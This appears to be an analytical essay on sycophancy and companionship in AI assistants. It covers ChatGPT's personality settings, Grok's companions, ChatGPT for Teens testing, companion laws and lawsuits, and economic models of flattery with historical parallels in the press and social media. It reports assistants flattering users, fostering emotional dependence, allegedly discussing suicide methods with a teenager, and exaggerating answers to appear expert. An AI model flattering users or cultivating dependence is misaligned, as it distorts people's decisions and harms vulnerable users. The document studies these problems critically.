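OpenAI did introduce a milder way to suit different tastes. Since November 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to choose a tone such as Friendly, Candid or Efficient, and OpenAI later added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Someone who wants bluntness and someone who wants encouragement can now use the same app. A franker competitor therefore has less to offer people like the large minority who did not choose the sycophantic assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

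These settings are meant to change the assistant's manner without changing the substance of its answers, so the Friendly and Candid versions should both tell the woman that she needs 300 subscribers. Whether they do depends partly on how OpenAI produces the settings, since training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate.

xAI went further and put companions into its assistant. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. As part of the same push for users, xAI released its sexualised companions and loosened its limits on sexual material, despite internal warnings.

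The result may have been a product that people use mainly for sexual content. In June 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported an estimate by two former xAI employees that more than half of Grok's traffic was pornographic images and videos, adult role play or similar material. Herald Business adds that even Grok's coding model received many such requests, apparently because it was cheaper. The estimate comes from only two people, and a minority of users who generate many images could account for most of the traffic. The blogger John Gruber (2026) doubted that investors in SpaceX, which now owns xAI, thought they were buying this kind of business.

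The companions also affected how others judged the rest of Grok. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, called Grok unsafe for teenagers. The full assessment found that the app was rated 13+ in Apple's store and that teenagers could reach its adult companions by lying about their age. A separate companion app could carry an adult rating without making it harder to offer the assistant to teenagers.

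The company, now called SpaceXAI, has since put more emphasis on work. Hall (2026) wrote in August, in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, that the company seemed to be repairing Grok's reputation, citing its purchase of the coding company Cursor and its launch of Grok Bot. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) gives examples of Grok Bot drafting emails, collecting receipts and reporting a fault in a website's checkout. SpaceXAI can do this without removing the companions, but it no longer relies on them to attract attention.

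Meta keeps its characters more separate from its assistant. It introduced characters with celebrities' faces in 2023, dropped them the next year, and let users create their own for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters but let them keep using the Meta AI assistant. OpenAI can't separate assistant from companion so easily, because people use ChatGPT for homework and companionship in the same conversation.

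### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI made the assistant itself less like a friend for teenagers. On 18 August 2026 it launched a version for users aged 13 to 17 that "should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence", or imply that it has feelings (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026)). OpenAI automatically gives this version to anyone who states an age in that range or whom its system estimates to be under 18. It also promised more frequent reminders to take a break (Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026)). OpenAI's head of child development, Allison Mishkin, said her team had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model (ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026)).

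The main criticism comes from Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, half before the launch and half after. They found that ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role play both before and after the launch. But its replies to 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar matters mostly stayed the same, sometimes almost word for word. When a tester said that friends thought she talked to it too much, both versions replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The new version still acted as a partner when asked, "Are you cheating on me?"

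ChatGPT for Teens is a useful test of whether a company can switch off companionship inside a combined product. OpenAI made it by adding instructions, filters and interface features to ChatGPT rather than building a separate model. Filters can catch explicit requests, but friendliness is part of ordinary replies and is harder to remove.

OpenAI made ChatGPT ask fewer questions, a habit that keeps people talking, but this also removed useful safety checks. Before the launch, almost every reply to a prompt that called for crisis help contained a question, and 28% ended with one. Afterwards, only 13% contained a question and 2% ended with one. Many of the lost questions were ones a doctor would ask, such as whether the teenager felt faint. Replies still often encouraged users to stay by closing with an offer to continue the conversation.

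The age estimates didn't work in the tests either. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They discussed middle school and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI's system moved none of these accounts to the teen version.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new settings may not explain every difference, and the testers didn't measure how consistently they scored replies. These problems matter less for the friendly replies, which the testers found had changed little. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" and that parents would have no way to tell. Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI to stop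 marketing it until it is safe.

### Laws that depend on the word "companion"

Governments have begun to write rules for AI companions, and a company's costs depend on whether its product counts as one.

| Rules | What counts as a companion | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026 | A chatbot that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over time | A plan for handling suicidal users; for known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human |
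| New York, in force since November 2025 | A system designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and continuing a personal dialogue | A plan for handling suicidal users; regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human |
| China, draft of December 2025 | A service that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with users | A reminder to pause after two hours; no obstacles to leaving; no designing for addiction or to replace social contact |

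New York's definition gives a general assistant a fairly clear way to stay outside the law. An assistant with memory that discusses personal matters already meets two of its three parts, but if it never asks about the user's feelings unprompted, its maker can argue that it doesn't meet the third. California's definition is harder to avoid because it depends on what a chatbot can do, and ChatGPT can clearly keep someone company. California exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use general assistants for more than that.

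A company that wants to stay outside these laws therefore has a reason to remove signs of affection, avoid questions about feelings and describe its product as a tool. The company has less reason to remove flattery, since none of the three definitions mentions agreement or praise. For example, an assistant that endorses every business plan could still fall outside New York's definition of a companion.

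A large company can easily meet the duties in the American laws, because it can write a plan and schedule reminders once for all its users. The penalties are a greater threat to small companies. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. Outside the top tenth of companion apps, the average app earned about $30,000 in the first half of 2025, so two days at the maximum penalty would equal its revenue for those six months. In California, injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The laws could therefore help products that combine an assistant with a companion by driving small companion apps out of business, though they also give general assistants a reason to be less affectionate.

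Other officials have paid less attention to the distinction. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. The seven included OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and xAI as well as Character.AI. The orders were requests for information and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

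In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to the makers of general assistants and companion apps about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test for such outputs before releasing a model, accept outside audits, and keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. These requests cover both kinds of product, so OpenAI can't avoid them by calling ChatGPT a tool. Although the letter isn't a law, the attorneys general warned that such outputs might break existing laws.

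### The lawsuits and their outcomes

The best-known case against a companion app began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the app's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They didn't publish the terms, and no court reached a verdict, so other companies still don't know how much such a case could cost them.

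A general assistant may not be safer from such claims, as the suits against OpenAI show. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. In another case, lawyers for a dead user's family say ChatGPT went from his "super-powered resource to a friend and confidante" and finally to a suicide coach, and they present the change from tool to companion as part of the harm. None of these suits had reached a verdict when OpenAI warned investors about them in March 2026.

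### When rivals choose the same model

Brand and law affect how much a company can gain from offering companionship, but its best choice also depends on what its competitors offer. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, analyse a market in which platforms choose AI models from a shared pool. Each user goes to the platform whose model suits her best, or picks at random if several are equally good. A platform earns:

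payoff = sum over groups of (group's share of all users × share of the group it wins × how well its model suits them)

One of their examples has two groups of equal size and two models. The version below uses their scores but invented names.

| | People who want company | People who want work done |
|---|---|---|
| Companion model | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| All-round model | 0.85 | 0.80 |

If two platforms both choose the all-round model, they split the users and earn 0.41 each. If one switches to the companion model, it wins everyone who wants company and earns 0.45, while its rival keeps the other users and earns 0.40. Neither platform can then earn more by switching, so they continue to offer different models, even though the all-round model is much better on average. If the all-round model suited both groups of users better, both platforms would choose it.

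The number of platforms also matters. In this example, with two platforms, a platform gains by switching to the companion model only if more than 46% of users want company. If ten platforms share the market equally and the other nine keep the all-round model, 9% is enough. With twenty platforms, the threshold falls to 4.5%. A platform with a small share gives up little by specialising, which may be why hundreds of small companies make companion apps while the largest companies sell all-round assistants.

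Wei and colleagues also argue that platforms converge when one type of user is common enough. That is plausible, but their formula for the required share doesn't fit their own example. The formula implies that both platforms would keep the all-round model if at least 18% of users wanted work done, but in the example a platform still gains by switching when 50% do. Their experiments used models that generate pictures of animals and vehicles, so the experiments don't test how people choose assistants.

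Platforms sometimes choose from a shared pool of models. In October 2026 Musk said that Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 alongside models from the image company Midjourney and the music company Suno, and that it would use whatever was most likely to give "the best outcome" (Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). If rivals can license the same model for work tasks, they may have to compete more on price, reach and personality.

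### A different personality for each user

The result changes if a platform can offer different models to different users. In the example above, each platform could give the companion model to people who want company and the all-round model to the rest. Each has a reason to do so whatever the other does, and both end up earning about 0.43. The two brands then offer the same thing, but users of the same app get different models. ChatGPT's personality settings are a small step in this direction.

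Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, study whether users benefit when companies compete to provide their assistants. In their model, companies have their own interests in what users do. A drug maker's medical chatbot, for example, could steer doctors towards its products. Each user picks the assistant that most improves her decisions. If companies can treat each user differently, competition gives every user nearly as much benefit as she would get from an assistant that used the information the companies share and served only her interests. This requires, among other things, that some mixture of the companies' interests comes close to each user's own.

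One of their examples shows why personalisation helps customers. Two companies know a fact that two customers need. The first company earns 1 point if customer A acts on the fact and 2 points if customer B doesn't know it and does nothing. The customers are reversed for the second company. If each company must give both customers the same answer, it earns 1 point by revealing the fact and 2 by staying silent, so both companies stay silent. If they can answer customers separately, the first company informs A and the second informs B. Both customers then learn the fact, and each company earns only 1 point.

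The crucial assumption is that users choose whatever is best for their decisions. Experiments by Bo and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues give reason to doubt it. If people choose by how an assistant makes them feel, the same competition will give each user the personality they enjoy most. Collina and colleagues tested whether companies' and users' interests were close enough by comparing how language models and demographic groups answered opinion surveys. The answers matched fairly well, but that is little evidence about whether companies profit from flattering people.

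Personalisation also removes a restraint on flattery. When every user gets the same personality, a company that flatters people who enjoy it also annoys people who just want help with a task, and some complain, as users did about GPT-4o in April 2025. A company that adapts its assistant to each user can flatter only those who respond well. Whether users notice depends partly on who sets the personality. A user who chooses the Candid personality has asked for frankness and can notice if she doesn't get it, but a user whose assistant gradually adapts to her reactions may never know that it answers other people differently.

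## How newspapers, television, search engines and social feeds divided their audiences

Like chatbots, some earlier products could either inform people or please them. American newspapers became less partisan as they gained readers in the late 1800s. Television audiences divided by taste once cable gave them an alternative to the news. Google Search remained a tool while social feeds competed for attention, even though advertisers paid for both. None of these markets closely resembles the chatbot market, but each offers some evidence about when a useful product wins.

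### How newspapers became independent

In 1870 most daily newspapers in large American cities openly supported a political party. Some parties funded papers directly, and others rewarded them with government printing contracts or jobs such as postmaster. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) traced how this changed over the next fifty years.

| Large US cities | 1870 | 1920 |
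|---|---|---|
| Dailies that claimed to be independent | 11% | 62% |
| Independent papers' share of circulation | 26% | 73% |
| Cities with a daily paper but no independent one | 78% | about 15% |
| Daily copies sold per 100 residents | 19 | 61 |

The 1920 figures include papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democrat". Without those, independents made up 40% of papers and had 44% of circulation, less than their 51% in 1880. A paper that claimed independence could still be biased, so Gentzkow and colleagues compared how newspapers covered two scandals, fifty years apart, that embarrassed Republican governments.

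In the Crédit Mobilier affair of 1872, the New York Sun published a letter suggesting that a congressman had bribed colleagues with shares in a railway construction company. Of the eight papers that supported the Republican president, Ulysses Grant, four never mentioned the letter and the other four took about two weeks to report it. Articles in the pro-Grant papers used "lie" or a synonym an average of 1.6 times in their first two paragraphs, compared with 0.5 times in independent papers. Independent papers could also be sensational, with headlines in the Sun including "The King of Frauds" and "Colossal Bribery".

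The Teapot Dome scandal began in 1922, when the government leased naval oil reserves to private companies. The interior secretary, Albert Fall, turned out to have taken loans from the oilmen. By then, accusations of lying had almost disappeared from news reports, but party papers still suppressed bad news. Three Republican papers printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks. Most city residents, however, could now read such news in an independent paper.

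Gentzkow and colleagues attribute the change to cheaper production, larger markets, advertising and competition. The real price of newsprint in 1910 was a fifth of what it had been in 1870. Daily circulation nationwide rose from 2.6 million in 1870 to 33 million in 1920, and advertising grew from 50% of newspaper income in 1880 to 64% in 1910. Their model explains why this would reduce bias. An owner who suppresses a story that hurts his party gains politically but loses readers, so he prints it only if:

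extra readers × (advertising revenue per reader − cost of printing a copy) > political cost of printing the story

Suppose a scandal would attract 5,000 extra readers worth half a cent each, or $25, and the party would pay the owner $100 to keep it quiet. The owner suppresses it because the payment is worth more than the readers. If the story would instead attract 50,000 readers worth one cent each, suppressing it would forgo $500, so he prints it.

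The evidence fits this model fairly well. Independent papers gained the most circulation in the cities that grew fastest, though population growth explains only about a third of their gain. Petrova (2009) found that 19th-century papers were more likely to be independent where advertising revenue was higher. The result was similar when she used only the differences in advertising rates that came from local rules on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution, so it is less likely that some other feature of rich cities explains the pattern.

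This history is reassuring about one kind of bias in chatbots. If OpenAI accepted a tent maker's money for favourable recommendations in ChatGPT, it would risk the trust of more than a billion users for one advertiser. But the history offers little evidence about sycophancy, because in the model readers want the facts, and owners and politicians press newspapers to hide them. With sycophancy, users themselves may prefer the biased answer, and a larger market then makes pleasing them more profitable. Gentzkow and colleagues acknowledge that growth needn't reduce bias when the bias comes from what customers want. They also found an exception among the newspapers they studied, the New York Herald, which had a huge circulation but was remarkably uninformative.

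### Two theories of why people get slanted news

Economists have two main explanations for how readers' preferences lead to slanted news, and they differ on whether competition helps. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to suit them. Suppose an accurate report has a slant of 0 and a reader's beliefs are at 10. If she dislikes inaccuracy and contradiction equally, and each further step from the truth or from her beliefs bothers her more than the last, she will be happiest with a report at 5.

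If every reader shares her beliefs, competing papers will all print reports at 5 and undercut one another on price, which makes the news cheaper but no more accurate. If half of the readers are at 10 and half at −10, the papers divide the market. They may also move further apart than their readers would like, because papers that differ more can charge more. Mullainathan and Shleifer write that competition "does not reduce, and may even exaggerate, media bias", as quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006).

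Someone who read papers on both sides could still get a balanced view. This was realistic in 1920, when the average adult in a large American city bought more than one newspaper a day. It is less realistic with chatbots, because most people settle on one general assistant.

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro offer the other explanation, that readers want accuracy but can't tell which sources are accurate, so they judge a source partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. A news company that wants a reputation for accuracy may therefore hold back evidence that contradicts its audience's beliefs, even if the company believes the evidence, according to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*.

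Suppose the woman with the houseplant business is 80% sure that it will succeed. She thinks her assistant is equally likely to be an expert that is always right or a guesser that is right half the time. If she takes its prediction at face value, the rules of probability determine how much she should trust the assistant afterwards.

| The assistant's prediction | Chance it is an expert, before she knows the outcome | Chance it is an expert, after the business fails |
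|---|---|---|
| Success | 62% | 0% |
| Failure | 29% | 67% |

An assistant that correctly predicts failure loses a user's trust at first and gains it only if she later learns that it was right. With these numbers, honesty earns more trust on average if she has at least a 33% chance of finding out. Competition can also help, because a rival may expose a wrong prediction.

But good advice can prevent the outcome that would have proved it right. If she keeps her job because the assistant warned her, she never learns that the business would have failed, and her trust stays at 29%. Honesty is then the better strategy only if flattery has at least a 54% chance of being exposed.

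Experiments with chatbots give some support to both theories. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often mistook sycophancy for objectivity, as Gentzkow and Shapiro would predict. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the people who chose the flattering assistant mainly valued feeling understood, which is closer to Mullainathan and Shleifer's view. Better ways of checking answers would help people who mistake agreement for accuracy but do little for people who knowingly prefer agreement.

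### What happened when television viewers could avoid the news

Broadcast television attracted viewers mostly with entertainment and sold their attention to advertisers. Yet it also informed many people who had little interest in news. Prior explains in *News vs. Entertainment* that people generally decided to watch television first and then picked the best programme available. Since the channels showed news in the early evening, people who would have preferred a comedy watched the news and learned something about politics. Cable television and the internet let them watch something else.

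Prior surveyed 2,358 Americans in 2002 and interviewed 1,650 of them again in 2003. Only 5% ranked news first among ten kinds of programme, while half neither put it in their top four nor said they disliked it. Among people with neither cable nor home internet, liking news made little difference to how much they knew about politics a year later. Among people with both, those who liked news most knew about 27% more than those who liked it least, after adjusting for what they knew at the start. The difference between the most and least educated was about 9%.

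Voting followed the same pattern. Among people who ranked news in their top three, cable and internet access was associated with a rise in the estimated chance of voting from 65% to 82%. Among those who were indifferent to news or disliked it, access was associated with a fall from 69% to 64%.

The division of the television audience is the nearest historical example of a split market. It happened because viewers chose different programmes, and it didn't require news programmes to become more entertaining. Today's general assistants resemble broadcast television in that people may get something they didn't come for. Someone who asks for help with a letter may also hear a frank opinion of her plans, which she would no longer hear if she took those plans to a companion app.

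However, a general assistant is harder to give up than the evening news was. People who found the news dull could stop watching without much inconvenience, but someone who moves her personal conversations to a companion app still needs help with her letters. Most people who seek company from AI already get it from general assistants.

More choice doesn't always divide people. *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps* (Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen, 2021) examined 18 established democracies from 1996 to 2015, when the share of people using the internet daily rose from 7% to more than 80%. In most of these countries, political knowledge didn't become more unequal. This may be because people come across news on social media without looking for it, or because they keep to a few familiar sources however many they have. Keeping to the familiar could also lead people to stay with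 a general assistant even if an app store offers hundreds of companions.

### Search engines and the cost of too many ads

Like social media, Google Search is free to users and funded by advertisers. But someone who searches usually has a question and can tell within seconds whether the results are relevant. Google earns money when she clicks on an ad, so it gains little from keeping her on the results page. Both conditions favour a quick and useful product.

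Google could still have spoiled Search by showing too many ads, and short A/B tests might have led it to do so. People click on extra ads at first, then learn to ignore them if the ads are poor. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this learning. Researchers showed one group of users a different selection of ads from a comparison group, typically for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what people had learned.

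To track users' learning over time, the researchers also showed the test ads to a new random group each day. This group and the long-term group saw the same ads that day, so only their past experience differed. Users' willingness to click moved gradually to a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen.

The effect was strong on smartphones, where Google cut the number of search ads by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business, and conclude that "more ads equals more money" is misguided in the long run. They worked on Google's search ads, which gave them an interest in this conclusion but also data that outsiders lacked.

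But fewer ads aren't always better. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes an experiment at a search engine that moved 17% of its most prominent ads to the side of the page for half of the users in the test. Those users then used the search engine less, and the decline lasted. Some of the ads had apparently been helping them. Together, the two results suggest that whether users stay depends more on how useful the ads are than on how many there are.

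An AI company could use Google's method to test a warmer personality. It could give one group the warmer version for three months, then give everyone the same version and compare how many people in each group kept coming back. By then, some of the warmer version's appeal would have worn off. But the method detects only what users learn from experience, and they are less likely to connect a failed business to an assistant's advice than a useless page to the ad that led them there.

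### Social feeds and what people want from them

People often open a social feed without a question in mind, so it is hard to tell when the feed has given them what they wanted. Companies have instead relied on signs of engagement. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of reaction, including whether the user would reply or spend at least two minutes on the post. More time on the feed also gives the company more chances to show ads.

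Facebook's experience suggests that a large company can tolerate people spending less time on its service. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new ranking that would favour "meaningful social interactions" over scrolling that critics called addictive. Ingram reports in *Zuckerberg changes Facebook's focus to be more 'meaningful'* that Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook for a while but said the change would help the business in the long run.

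WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) reports that earlier changes, including some to video recommendations, had already reduced time on Facebook by about 5% in the last quarter of 2017. That was 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each daily user. The number of daily users still rose from 1.37 billion to 1.4 billion, and advertising revenue for the year grew by nearly 50%.

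The revenue figure covers all of 2017, so it can't show that the lost time had no effect on Facebook's revenue. Nieman Lab also asked whether people had already been turning away from Facebook, in which case Zuckerberg would have been taking credit for a decline he hadn't caused. The new goal of social interaction was still a form of engagement, and people may not be glad to have had some interactions, such as a furious argument with a cousin.

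In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked people directly which posts they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated the tweets in random order.

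The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users valued them slightly more overall (0.06), but valued the political ones less (−0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets, so a company that looked only at time spent would have missed users' lower opinion of the political tweets.

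Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. These tweets were happier and less angry, but fewer came from the other political side. There was also less hostility towards the user's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This part of the study was exploratory and had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from. Still, it suggests that AI companies may not avoid sycophancy by asking users what they like instead of measuring how long they stay, because users may also prefer answers that agree with them.

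### How much use people regret

People can also use a product more than they want to. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, using an app that recorded time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid one group $2.50 for every hour its members cut from their use over three weeks. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, its members still spent 12 minutes a day less than unpaid participants, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit.

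Another group could set daily time limits on each app. Without being paid to, 89% set limits, and use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. People content with their app use would have had no reason to pay for the tool.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results with an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

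People can overuse a product and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that these self-control problems cost about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the benefit users get from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. That helps explain how a feed can keep its users even though many regret some of the time they spend on it.

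General assistants are a long way from this so far. The 48 minutes of unwanted use is nearly seven times as long as the average user spends on ChatGPT in a day. The evidence of habit is also weaker, since the two-week break in Zhao and colleagues' trial didn't clearly reduce later use. Heavily used companion apps such as Character.AI are closer to social feeds. But social media also keeps people because their friends are there, whereas someone can leave a chatbot without losing touch with anyone.

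The success of time limits suggests that a combined product could be more useful if people chose its settings in advance. For example, a user can select ChatGPT's Candid personality before she asks about something on which she would welcome flattery. But Allcott and colleagues guided participants through setting their limits, and they expect that only offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. A setting that users have to find for themselves may therefore do little for most of them.

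Courts may add to the pressure on companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial. In such cases it is hard to distinguish an addictive feature from one that people simply enjoy. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether people would want the feature if they could choose in advance. The "one more thing" farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment would probably fail that test, since they mostly delayed people who still wanted to leave.

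### What makes chatbots different

A newspaper has to find a slant that thousands of readers will accept, and a feed mostly selects from posts other people have written, but a chatbot writes each answer for one person. In the example of slanted news, readers with beliefs at 10 and at 4 might have to share a newspaper, but an assistant could give one a report at 5 and the other a report at 2. Its answers needn't be more extreme, because an assistant that already suits its user has less reason to exaggerate than rival papers trying to stand apart from each other. But it could distort the news as much as each user finds comfortable, including users whose views are too unusual to support a newspaper.

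Chatbots also do work that users can check. A newspaper reader in 1872 couldn't easily find out who owned shares in Crédit Mobilier, but someone who asks a chatbot for a formula can try it immediately. This gives useful assistants an advantage that newspapers and feeds didn't have, except on questions whose answers users can't easily check, such as whether to leave a husband.

Normally, only the user reads a chatbot's answer. When Republican papers ignored the Crédit Mobilier letter, their rivals could print it, and historians could still count the omissions more than a century later. Competitors and critics can't quote a chatbot's private answer about a business plan unless the user shares it. Researchers can send test questions to many models, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, but those models have no information about the invented person asking. Outsiders rarely see the answers an assistant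 gives after months of conversation with a real user, which may be the ones that most need outside criticism.

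## How each outcome would affect the pressure to keep assistants honest

Outsiders rarely see what an assistant tells a particular user, so most of the pressure to keep it honest has to come from its customers. They can catch its mistakes, learn to discount its flattery, or pay for a different assistant. How much this helps depends partly on whether people use the same product for work and for personal troubles.

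### Checks, reputation and buyers at work

People can immediately test a formula an assistant gives them, but they may never learn whether its praise for a business plan was deserved. Checking therefore rewards honesty only on questions with testable answers, and people tend to want flattery on the others.

Reputation does the most to keep assistants honest when their failures are easy to show to other people. ChatGPT's encouragement of a soggy cereal café in April 2025 made an effective complaint because it was obviously absurd. When an assistant is slightly too kind about many ordinary plans, no single response is bad enough to be worth sharing.

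Employers are harder to win over with flattery than consumers are. An employer choosing an assistant for 5,000 people can first test it on last year's contracts, whose right answers it already knows. The employer also loses money when the assistant makes mistakes. This should favour accuracy more strongly than consumer subscriptions do, because the employees who enjoy the flattery don't decide whether to renew. But an employer has little reason to test how an assistant talks about marriages, and the maker can sell employers a less flattering version than the one it offers consumers.

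### Users who discount flattery

Flattery does less damage if people expect it. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the damage by comparing people who had leaned in opposite directions before making a decision. Among those who decided alone, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat with the ordinary, already sycophantic chatbot, people who had leaned towards a higher choice came down by 0.11 and those who had leaned towards a lower one went up by 0.10. This narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

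Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups apart, and only 10% predicted that it would bring them together by as much as it did. They had just answered a question about whether the chatbot would be sycophantic, which may have made them more pessimistic. The measure they had to predict was slightly different and showed a smaller effect, with the groups moving 0.13 closer.

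The groups moved closer in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the effect was at least marginally significant in only ten. In one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, they moved apart by a marginally significant amount. Moral tasks did not differ detectably from the rest. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which matters because people can converge on a bad decision.

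The more sycophantic chatbot brought the groups only 0.03 closer, indistinguishable from no effect. The extra flattery removed about 85% of the benefit. It also made people more confident. On tasks with no right answer, confidence rose by 0.13 standard deviations after the ordinary chat and by 0.20 after the more sycophantic one, even though the more sycophantic chatbot mentioned fewer facts.

Conlon and Schwardmann explain these results with a simple model. Two users disagree about some quantity, and the assistant has an estimate of its own. Its reply is a compromise between accuracy and agreement, so it moves that estimate a fixed distance towards what each user already thinks:

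reply to the user with the higher belief = assistant's estimate + flattery

reply to the user with the lower belief = assistant's estimate − flattery

Each user has a rough idea of how much the assistant flatters people. She first undoes the flattery she expects, then averages the result with her own belief:

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × corrected reply

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger the more reliable she thinks the assistant is compared with her own judgement. Subtracting one user's new belief from the other's, and then subtracting the old gap, gives:

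change in the gap = w × (2 × unexpected flattery − old gap)

The factor of 2 appears because flattery pushes the two users in opposite directions. If they get exactly the flattery they expect, the term it multiplies is zero and the advice brings them closer together, however sycophantic it is. If the unexpected part of the flattery equals half the original gap between them, the advice no longer brings them closer.

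Suppose the woman with the houseplant business expects 300 subscribers within a year, and her sister expects 100. The assistant's own estimate is 200. Both sisters expect the assistant to shift its estimate by 40 subscribers to please them. Each corrects for this and gives the corrected reply the same weight as her own belief, so w is 0.5.

| Actual flattery | Replies to the two sisters | Replies after correction | New beliefs | Gap |
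|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 240 and 160 | 200 and 200 | 250 and 150 | 100 |
| 90 | 290 and 110 | 250 and 150 | 275 and 125 | 150 |
| 140 | 340 and 60 | 300 and 100 | 300 and 100 | 200 |
| 160 | 360 and 40 | 320 and 80 | 310 and 90 | 220 |

If flattery adds 140 subscribers to the assistant's estimate, 100 more than the sisters expect, each sister subtracts the 40 she expected and is left with the number she already believed. If flattery adds any more than that, they would have done better not to ask.

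Erratic flattery also harms even people who judge it correctly on average, because in the model w falls as flattery becomes less predictable. If the assistant's estimate is as uncertain as the user's own belief, w is 0.5 when flattery is perfectly predictable. If unpredictable flattery doubles the variance of the corrected reply, w falls to a third, and the sisters' gap shrinks by 67 instead of 100. An assistant that adapts its praise to each user's mood without saying so would be hard to correct for.

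Some evidence fits the idea that people learn to discount sycophancy. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved 0.29 standard deviations closer after the ordinary chat, compared with 0.07 for those who used it less. After the more sycophantic chat, people who already asked AI for personal advice moved 0.12 closer, while the others did not converge. But regular users may instead trust AI more and so give more weight to the facts it offers, which would produce the same pattern.

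Users who discount an assistant's flattery protect themselves from it, but they also weaken the market pressure against it. Someone who mentally subtracts 40 from every estimate has no reason to switch to a franker assistant that would give her the lower number directly.

### When users check only what surprises them

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that even users who check answers can give a company a reason to flatter them. In their model, a company advertises its assistant's accuracy, perhaps on graduate mathematics. A user with a tax question can't tell whether the assistant is equally good at tax. The company wants her to think it is, and gains nothing directly from agreeing with her.

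If she never checks, the company does best by exaggerating. A well-informed adviser often reaches conclusions far from what the client expected, while a poorly informed one who is honest stays closer to the client's view. So a weak model looks more expert if it gives bolder answers. (In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory of news, agreeing with the reader makes a source look accurate, but there the source only says which of two things is true. Here it gives an estimate, which can be more or less bold.)

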